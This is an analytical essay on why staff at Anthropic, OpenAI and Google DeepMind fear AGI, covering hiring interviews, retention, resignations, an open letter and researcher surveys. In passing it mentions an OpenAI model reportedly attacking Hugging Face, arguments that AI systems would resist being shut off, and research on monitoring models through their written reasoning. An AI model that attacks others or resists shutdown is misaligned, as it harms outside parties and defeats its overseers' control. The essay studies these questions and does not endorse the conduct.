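Dario Amodei has reportedly expressed two different views of why people join Anthropic. Writing in *Scoop* in August 2026, Mills (2026) cited a source who said Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The Next Web described this as a fear that recruits came for the pay, and reported the retort that Anthropic pays the most. In a blog post on 30 November, which Fore quotes, Amodei wrote that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice". He asked them to explain this to the companies they turned down, in the hope that rivals would copy the practice.

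Both answers could be true of different people. The first probably reflects a real concern, because it came from an unnamed source and makes the company look bad, whereas the second is also good publicity. That concern is in tension with Amodei's remark, in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel reported by Fortune, that everyone at Anthropic "has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason".

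People had a strong financial reason to join. Fore reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price, and that an estimated 598 employees other than the founders held more than $100 million each. These figures are a poor guide to what a typical newcomer received, because early staff got their shares when they were cheap. But Mills cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, which suggests that they too expect high pay.

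Some recruits gave up considerable status. Peter Bailis left his post as chief technology officer of the software company Workday in 2025 to become an ordinary engineer at Anthropic, according to *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Such a move could reflect fear of AGI, hope of a fortune or a desire to work on the best models.

### Anthropic's culture interview

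Every candidate at Anthropic has to pass a "culture interview". Daniela Amodei said in a video posted around 2024 that the company had held them "since day one". The Washington Post's report, excerpted by Slashdot, cites an archived careers page from May 2022 as evidence of the practice. The interview is one of up to five rounds of interviews and tests, and candidates normally may not use AI in live interviews, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*.

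Mills reports that an employee nominated for the task conducts the interview. That employee can come from any department, so someone in marketing may assess an engineer. 虎嗅网 reports that a low score is enough to reject a candidate who has passed every technical round. This resembles the screening step in Benjamin Schneider's model, since current employees choose the newcomers.

The company suggests questions but does not fully script them, so candidates' accounts differ. Interviewers ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. Kevin Landucci, a Californian career coach quoted by 虎嗅网, says they then ask what the candidate thought at the time, what they did and how they judge it now. He advises people to let their discomfort show, and to choose a dilemma that would make anyone hesitate without threatening their employer's foundations, such as a disputed decision about users' data. Candidates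 who follow this advice practise looking torn, which makes it harder for interviewers to tell whether a candidate was really troubled by the dilemma.

Daniela Amodei likes to ask candidates which unusual beliefs they hold, and when they have stuck to one in an uncomfortable situation. She says she cares less about the belief than about whether the candidate can defend it when challenged. Interviewers also give credit for reasoned criticism of Anthropic. If this description is accurate, a thoughtful sceptic about AGI could pass the interview.

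One rejected candidate, a researcher who interviewed in 2025, had a different experience. The researcher talked about immediate dangers, such as people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, but the interviewer kept interrupting and apparently found these concerns superficial. This is a single account from someone with reason to be disappointed, and the interviewer might have disliked the reasoning rather than the topic. But it is the most direct evidence that a candidate's beliefs about AI, and not just their character, affect the hiring decision.

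The best-known question is about money. One applicant told Mills that the interviewer asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remember a milder version, about safety measures that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said the interview had not always included the question, and posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. So Anthropic seems to have added it as its shares became valuable. One Blind user told the interviewer they would not be happy if their shares were worth nothing, and got the impression that this was the wrong answer.

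A candidate in 2026 only has to say that they could bear a loss, and anyone who has read Mills's article can prepare an answer. Vendrov had to give something up when his recruiter invited him to pledge most of his equity to charity in 2022. The question may still deter some people who are coming for the shares, since they learn from it that the company says it might sacrifice the shares' value.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was also sending candidates two long essays by Dario Amodei before the interview, and interviewers then questioned them about his ideas, according to a summary of the Washington Post's investigation in Sing Tao Daily (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper. One candidate failed that round in the spring. A hiring manager texted them afterwards that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview", according to a screenshot the Post reviewed.

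*Sing Tao Daily* likens the process to an interrogation of believers. That reads too much into a joke that was probably meant to console someone, though the joke does suggest that people inside the company know how the interview looks from outside. Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, reports that some researchers call the company "cultish", and considers its staff perhaps the most ideologically devoted at any AI developer. The essays are a more serious problem, because they make it harder to tell what recruits believed before they joined. A candidate who has just read what the chief executive thinks can repeat it an hour later, so passing the interview is weaker evidence of a belief than a blog post the candidate wrote two years earlier.

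Anthropic has not published how many otherwise successful candidates fail its culture interview, so outsiders cannot tell whether its screening is strong enough to preserve the founders' outlook through such rapid growth.

### Hiring at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither of the other labs is known for a comparable round. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, has said that the company should screen more than it does, though this is his opinion and doesn't describe how its interviews work.

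Jacob Coxon trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the risks well. Stricter screening at Anthropic could explain this difference, but so could self-selection, since the two companies have very different reputations.

Google, by contrast, began in 2026 to let candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews, and interviewers assess their "AI fluency". Brian Ong, a vice-president of recruiting, said this brought the interview closer to the job. The change applies to Google in general, and DeepMind may have its own practice. Assessing AI fluency also doesn't show whether a candidate fears AI. The best-documented screening for belief at DeepMind is still Legg's habit of talking to applicants about AGI, and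 he can't have done that with most of its thousands of employees.

Journalists have written far more about Anthropic's interviews than about those at the other two companies, so some of the contrast may come from the reporting. OpenAI could be asking similar questions that no one has leaked.

### Retention and moves between labs

The most quoted figures on retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Its 2025 report found that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees for two years, the best rate among its peers, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

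SignalFire invests in start-ups and helps them recruit, so a widely read ranking of employers is good advertising for it. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but they need careful reading. Anthropic leads DeepMind in retention by only two percentage points, though its lead in direct moves is very large. The number of direct moves also depends on company size. In late 2023 OpenAI had more than two and a half times as many employees as Anthropic, so even if people had left each company for the other at the same rate, more would have moved to Anthropic than to OpenAI.

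DeepMind's figure may owe something to its contracts. According to Fortune (2025), these bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while DeepMind keeps paying their salaries. OpenAI has relied more on money, and some of its top researchers can earn more than $10 million a year. Both methods can keep people at a lab without changing what they believe.

Amodei attributes Anthropic's retention to its mission. In 2025 he said that many of his employees had turned down huge offers from Meta and that he had refused to match them (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*). Commitment to the mission is a fair explanation, but employees who only wanted to get rich might have stayed too, because the company's value was rising so fast.

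High retention also limits how much departures can change what a lab's staff believe. If half of the staff are believers and 20% of the staff leave over two years, all of them non-believers, the believers' share rises only to 62.5%. Hiring has therefore probably shaped what Anthropic's staff think much more than departures have. Departures could have a larger effect at OpenAI, where people left faster, and most of all in its small safety teams.

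### The board crisis and the resignations of 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors made the decision: Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had ties to effective altruism; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The board did not give safety as its reason, though people often describe the crisis as a fight between safety and profit.

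More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

The staff letter is poor evidence of what people at OpenAI thought about AGI. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if the company had. Someone who feared AGI could also have signed, on the grounds that the researchers' work would be no safer at Microsoft. The effect on the board is clearer, since two of the three directors who left had been its links to effective altruism.

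Several safety researchers left over the following year. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He had feared an AI takeover since before he joined, and he still did when he left, but he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to people's shares, but he didn't know that it would, so his views are very hard to explain by his financial interests.

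Jan Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May. Together they had led its "superalignment" team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date. Leike, who was already a safety researcher when he joined OpenAI, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic before the end of the month. His move made OpenAI's staff slightly less worried about AI's dangers on average and Anthropic's slightly more worried, without changing the average across the two companies.

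Sutskever's views when he co-founded OpenAI are poorly documented, but by 2017 he was writing about the danger of an AGI dictatorship. When he left OpenAI, he said he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI. A month later he announced a company called Safe Superintelligence, so he may have overstated his confidence to be polite.

That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. If he was right, nearly half of them had left within months, while SignalFire's figures imply that the company as a whole lost about a third of its people over two years. That would be the clearest case at any of the three labs of one group leaving at a higher rate than the rest. However, the estimate comes from a critic and depends on whose work counts as AGI safety.

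The public resignations are an unrepresentative sample of departures. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which listed dangers from misinformation to human extinction and asked companies not to punish criticism about risk. Six of the 13 signatories stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing their concerns. If so, an unknown number of earlier leavers had similar views and kept quiet. People who left because they thought the talk of AGI was overblown would have had little reason to announce it, which biases the record in the other direction.

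### Leaving Anthropic

Anthropic benefited from OpenAI's losses and for some time had few public resignations of its own. In February 2026 a safety researcher left, partly to write poetry, after becoming distressed by the pace of progress and the company's role in it. Newton (2026), who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, recalls in *The AI safety vibe shift* that this caused only a minor stir. Axios' *AI+* (2026) grouped the departure with warnings that month from people at OpenAI and other companies.

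Coxon's resignation on 7 September reached a far larger audience. His post accusing both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives" drew 159 million views. He had spent three years on pretraining, which makes models more capable, whereas disillusioned staff are usually pictured as safety researchers. There is no record of what he believed when he joined OpenAI. When he left Anthropic, he thought its staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly as they would.

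Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that people there believe AI could kill all humans. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He had been giving similar warnings since at least 2022. But he stayed at Anthropic because he thinks it is "trying its best".

Coxon and Hubinger both think that AI may kill everyone, but they differ on whether to trust Anthropic. If they are typical, departures do little to change how much the company's staff fear AI. Since the people who leave have stopped believing that the company makes things better, those who remain would be more united in thinking that Anthropic should be the one to build AI.

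Shaya Zarkesh's account in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) supports this. He says he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he thought it selected altruistic people who understood the risks. He calls himself an early employee, though the company was more than three years old by then. He worked on reinforcement learning and later led a research infrastructure team. He left in about August 2026, in part because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

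He still thinks the company selects for altruists, and sees this as part of the problem. Altruists who believe their company is the most responsible one have a moral reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify weakening a safety policy. He adds that the case for racing depends on distrusting OpenAI, so staff have a motive to keep distrusting it. A former employee who spoke anonymously to the Washington Post described the same belief, that "it's responsible to acquire more power" because Anthropic is the one acquiring it.

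Zarkesh had doubts while he was at Anthropic, but he became much surer of them in the three months after he left, during which he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. He says he did not see the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he left. This is good testimony that colleagues and identity can keep a person from giving up a belief. But some of the people he talked to afterwards presumably influenced him too, as his colleagues had.

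Part of the community that supplied Anthropic's first employees has also turned against it. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Coxon spoke to them. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If readers of the forums come to agree, fewer of them will apply, and Anthropic will have to look elsewhere for employees who share its beliefs.

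### The dismissals at OpenAI and Bengio's appeal

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

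Korbak and Balesni had worked on safety before they joined. In 2025, when Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at the evaluation group Apollo Research, they were lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which argues that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Less is on record about Wang's earlier views. All three left in disagreement with their employer, but none appears to have changed their mind about whether AI is dangerous.

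The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost three people whose job was to look for danger. The three also wrote that they feared how the company had communicated about the matter had discouraged open disagreement. If it did, it may become harder to tell which of the employees who stay agree with the company.

Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) a day before OpenAI's announcement. He has never worked at any of the three labs. If many people followed his advice, later polls would show the remaining staff as less worried, even though nobody had changed their mind. There seems to be no count of how many people have left because of his appeal.

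### The letter of July 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is the nearest thing to a count of worried staff at each lab. It warned of "a real risk" that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder, two non-profits helped to organise the letter, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, which Adler co-founded.

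More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed on the first day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave a higher total the next day, and by September it was above 1,300. A copy of the list saved on the first evening by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Trask counted slightly later and divided by the LinkedIn headcounts:

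| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. The true gap with DeepMind is probably wider, because some Google signatories work in other parts of the company, such as its cloud business, while the headcount appears to cover DeepMind alone.

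The order is consistent with what is known about the three companies' founders and hiring, but also with people signing when their boss does. Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders signed, and the company publicly supported the letter. OpenAI supported it too, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed, but Altman was not among the leading signatories that the press and Mowshowitz named. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so a low share of signatories among all staff may partly reflect whom they invited.

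Most employees did not sign, though not necessarily because they disagreed. Some had not heard of the letter on its first day, and others may have worried about their careers. Almost a quarter of the first signatories, 267 of the 1,134, withheld their names, which suggests that signing felt risky to them even though their employers supported the letter.

Signing the letter also does not show that a person expects a catastrophe. The letter never mentions extinction, and Mowshowitz, who admired it, thought it was deliberately vague so that people with different views could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised that vagueness. Signatories' comments range widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that humanity must coordinate to survive. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping AI and looked forward to sharing the galaxy with artificial superintelligences,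 but wanted time for more work on alignment.

The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and other sales staff from Anthropic, who are unlikely to have reached their view by running experiments. It also includes Coxon and Wang, who by mid-October had both left the company they worked for when they signed.

A few comments hint at when people became worried. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote of choosing a career in AGI safety in the belief that highly capable AI could go very well or very badly, which sounds like self-selection. McCoy wrote that recent events had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought. An OpenAI model had attacked the company Hugging Face shortly before the letter appeared, so this may be a case of exposure. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now wrote, "I kind of wish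 it was harder."

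## What surveys show about the beliefs of lab staff and other researchers

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" chose to sign, and nobody counted the people who read the letter and disagreed. A survey can count both groups, and can also cover researchers who have never worked at a lab. The beliefs of lab staff are unusual only if researchers elsewhere worry less or expect AGI later. Several surveys and interview studies since 2022 allow some version of that comparison, but few separate frontier lab staff from others in industry.

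### Safety researchers, academics and industry

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those on the list had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. It also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, who supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the survey, AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for five of the statements:

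| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
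| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The safety researchers' answers differ considerably from the others', as one would expect of people recruited mainly through a safety fellowship. The gap between academics and industry is too small to mean much. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7, and every industry average is a multiple of 1/14, so probably only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry answered. If one person in industry had answered 5 instead of 1 on the first statement, the industry average would have been higher than the academics'.

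The first statement is also mild. Overall, 77% agreed with it and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers 738 researchers who answered in the summer of 2022, about 17% of those invited, and 2,778 who answered in October 2023. All of them had recently published in leading AI venues.

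In 2023, between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A lab employee who puts the risk at 10% is therefore near the middle of the field. About two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

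The labs' founders differ more from other researchers on timing. In its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast in 2023 gave this a 50% chance by 2047, about twenty years later than Shane Legg's date for AGI, though his definition of AGI is probably easier to meet.

The wording of a question can move the date by almost as much. Respondents who had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who had to give the probability for particular years put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved to 2116. Wording alone could therefore make a poll of lab staff differ by decades from a poll of academics.

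It is also unclear whether researchers in industry worry more than academics. In Field's small sample, they worried slightly less. For *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) interviewed 97 AI researchers and found no big difference. But Gates also cites, without having checked it, someone else's analysis of the 2022 AI Impacts data, which found more worry in industry. People in industry were more likely than academics to give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and at least a 5% chance of a bad outcome because people cannot control AI.

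These results may conflict because "industry" is a broad category. It includes researchers who improve a shop's product recommendations as well as those who train Claude.

The two sectors differ more clearly in how much they trust companies. In a survey published in 2025, Pew Research Center found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Comparisons between employers need care, however, because the experts' views also differed by gender. Among them, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. A company that employs more men than a university department would therefore probably look more optimistic, even if working there did not change anyone's views.

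### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked participants how well they knew some terms from machine learning and from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

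People who knew such terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. This may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and fellows on a safety programme would learn its vocabulary there. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

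The survey included a small experiment that tested the idea more directly. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to show that the reading had caused it. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

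Gates interviewed researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Gates put two arguments to each researcher and asked whether they seemed valid. One was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

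Researchers who had already heard of AI safety and researchers at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more likely to accept both arguments. Those who rejected the arguments had a lower h-index (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone) on average. These patterns are tentative, because Gates looked at many relationships and did not correct for that. Still, they don't support the idea that only marginal researchers took the danger seriously.

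Five to six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new in their work. Neither their AI timelines nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted who would be affected.

If an hour of discussion can do this, colleagues at a lab could presumably do more. But the participants were replying to the person who had made the arguments to them, and some may have said their beliefs had changed just to be polite. The question also didn't ask how their beliefs had changed, so a few may have become less worried.

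### Staff at the frontier labs

The most direct comparison between lab staff and academics comes from interviews about AI systems that do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier lab, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or at non-profits. The interviewers counted Meta and xAI as frontier labs alongside Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

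They found seven participants through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and contacts from MATS, which also funded the study. They tried to offset the bias in this selection by asking participants to suggest people who would disagree with them.

Twenty of the 25 people interviewed ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most lab researchers saw a fairly clear path from current systems to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

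The two groups also described different workplaces. Everyone working at a lab at the time said people there regularly discussed AI improving itself. One said the leaders bring up these worries themselves, and another said even colleagues who are not "believers in AGI" join in. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Another said an academic who raises it risks seeming "a bit of a crackpot", the same fear Legg had described in 2009.

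Participants offered several explanations for the divide, all of them opinions about why other people believe what they do. A former lab researcher put it down mostly to first-hand experience of how fast AI had improved, and of hearing objections that later proved false. Some lab staff said that "deep believers" in academia often move to the labs. Sceptics pointed out that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

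Seven people can't represent the tens of thousands who work at these companies. A single researcher also coded all the themes. Field and colleagues used Claude to classify each person's position for the charts that compare the groups. The divide between labs and universities is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a larger panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts have answered a new set of questions roughly once a month since June 2025. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

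Forecasts differed little between the four groups. The average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, the one closest to the lab heads' predictions. This compares a panel with a few chief executives, so it doesn't establish a gap between the labs and everyone else. Twenty people from five companies are too few to show whether ordinary lab staff agree with their bosses.

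In later rounds, the panel answered more direct questions about AGI and catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

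The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely it was that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median estimate was 10% if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progressed slowly. Neither report gives separate figures for lab staff.

### Who answers, and what they can say

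Murphy and colleagues compared the people who joined their panel with those they had invited. People with ties to effective altruism, broadly defined, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded.

The panel pays experts about $167 per survey, which takes the median expert 44 minutes. That is generous by academic standards but unlikely to persuade lab employees who hold shares worth millions to take part.

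To correct for the shortage of lab staff in the sample, Murphy and colleagues gave each lab employee's answers about twice the weight, which hardly changed the results. But this weighting can't correct for any differences between the lab staff who chose to answer and those who didn't.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 300 fear a catastrophe (these figures are invented). If 20% of those 300 and 5% of the other 700 answer a survey about AI risk, 60 of the replies will come from people who fear a catastrophe and 35 from people who don't. The share of staff who fear a catastrophe would then appear to be 63%, when it is really 30%.

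The bias could also run the other way, if worried staff fear that their employer will recognise them. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to their survey at similar rates. This suggests little bias on the traits they could check, but those did not include the opinions of people who never replied.

Confidentiality causes a different problem. Field and colleagues made their participants anonymous, let them review their quotations before publication, and described each of the seven lab employees only as a research scientist at a frontier AI company. This probably made people more candid, but it prevents readers from comparing Anthropic's staff with OpenAI's. Details such as where someone studied and what they wrote before they were hired would show when they formed a belief, but could also identify them. The researchers also promised to delete the transcripts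 after the study, so nobody will be able to compare these interviews with later ones.

Lab staff have a duty of confidentiality to their employers. A researcher who became worried after testing an unreleased model may be free to say they are worried but not to describe the test. They may then sound to an interviewer much like a colleague who reached the same view by reading LessWrong ten years ago.

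### When the belief was formed

None of these studies dates the beliefs of lab staff, although several contain some information about change:

| Study | Are frontier-lab staff separate? | Information about change |
|---|---|---|
| Field | No | Ratings before and after a short reading |
| Grace and colleagues | No | Similar surveys of different samples in 2022 and 2023 |
| Gates | No | Self-reported effect of the interview after five to six months |
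| Field and colleagues | Yes, seven current and four former | A question about motivation, but no dates for beliefs |
| Murphy and colleagues | Counted, and used for weighting | Repeated forecasts by the same people |

The AI Impacts surveys contain the largest shift. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved by thirteen years, to 2047. ChatGPT, which anyone could try, came out between those two surveys and probably led many researchers to revise their forecasts. Grace and colleagues did not question exactly the same people both times, so part of the shift could come from who answered. They also recruited from four more publication venues in 2023, but researchers from those venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the added venues are an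 unlikely explanation.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026 how important a technology AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06. Despite rapid progress in AI between the surveys, 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) who answered both times stayed within one point of their first answer.

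No published study seems to have followed people from before a frontier lab hired them until after they had worked there. The institute's panel could provide some cases, since Murphy and colleagues plan to run it for at least three years, but very few of its 339 experts are likely to join a lab in that time. Murphy and colleagues record each member's employer at enrolment, so they would need to ask again to identify those who do.

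Applicants to MATS would be a better group to follow, because there are far more of them and some will end up at the labs. Researchers could ask all of them the same questions when they apply and every year afterwards, including those who are rejected or take other jobs. This would show what future lab staff believed before they were hired, and provide a comparison group who lived through the same years of AI progress outside the labs.

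## Selection, experience or incentive as the cause of agreement

No study has followed people into the labs, so the argument about why their staff agree relies on individual careers, public statements and a few insiders' impressions. Someone at a lab may believe that AGI is near, that it is dangerous, and that their own company should build it. None of these beliefs implies the others, but people on all sides of the argument tend to treat them as one.

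| Person | AGI is near | AGI is dangerous | Own company should build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman, 2015 | Unsure | Yes | Yes |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Trusts it enough to stay |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The causes of agreement may also differ from belief to belief. New models give people evidence about how near AGI is, while the belief that it is dangerous rested almost entirely on argument until recently. People's views on whether a particular company should build AGI depend on what they think of its leaders and rivals, so loyalty and money can more easily influence them.

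### Selection without bad faith

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on LessWrong, Vojta Kovarik imagines an AI company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no effect otherwise, and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. In purely financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for a company than bankruptcy. A company that considered only its finances would therefore choose a 10% chance of losing everything over the certain loss of a fifth of its business.

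A company's staff can sincerely underestimate the risk without any manager having planned it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the true risk is 10%, and five equally able candidates honestly estimate it at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, which average 10%. If only those who put it at 5% or less end up at the company, the two recruits' estimates average 3.5%. Kovarik notes that a preference for people with low estimates could hide inside something as vague as "culture fit".

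Kovarik offers this as a possible mechanism, without claiming it is the main one. Kovarik also warns that a critic who finds no sign of biased hiring can always suppose the bias works even more indirectly, and then no evidence could count against the theory.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied with some guesses about the company. Gao thought selective hiring was "very real", because many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI and the most concerned employees often leave because of stress. Gao guessed that the vast majority of staff did not see extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, and that most probably did not take AGI itself very seriously. Gao doubted that OpenAI fired people for caring about the risk, or that secrecy between teams had much effect on how worried staff were.

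If Gao is right, self-selection has left OpenAI with less worried staff than it would otherwise have. At Anthropic, the culture interview and the company's reputation probably have the opposite effect. Selection could therefore explain differences between the labs, such as the share of staff who signed the July letter.

Selection most convincingly explains why staff think their own company should build AGI, since anyone who thinks Anthropic shouldn't exist is unlikely to apply there. One commenter on Kovarik's essay was troubled that staff at so many companies think their own would use power better than whoever replaced it. They can't all work for the most responsible company, so evidence alone can't have convinced them all that they do.

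### The labs as carriers of an ideology

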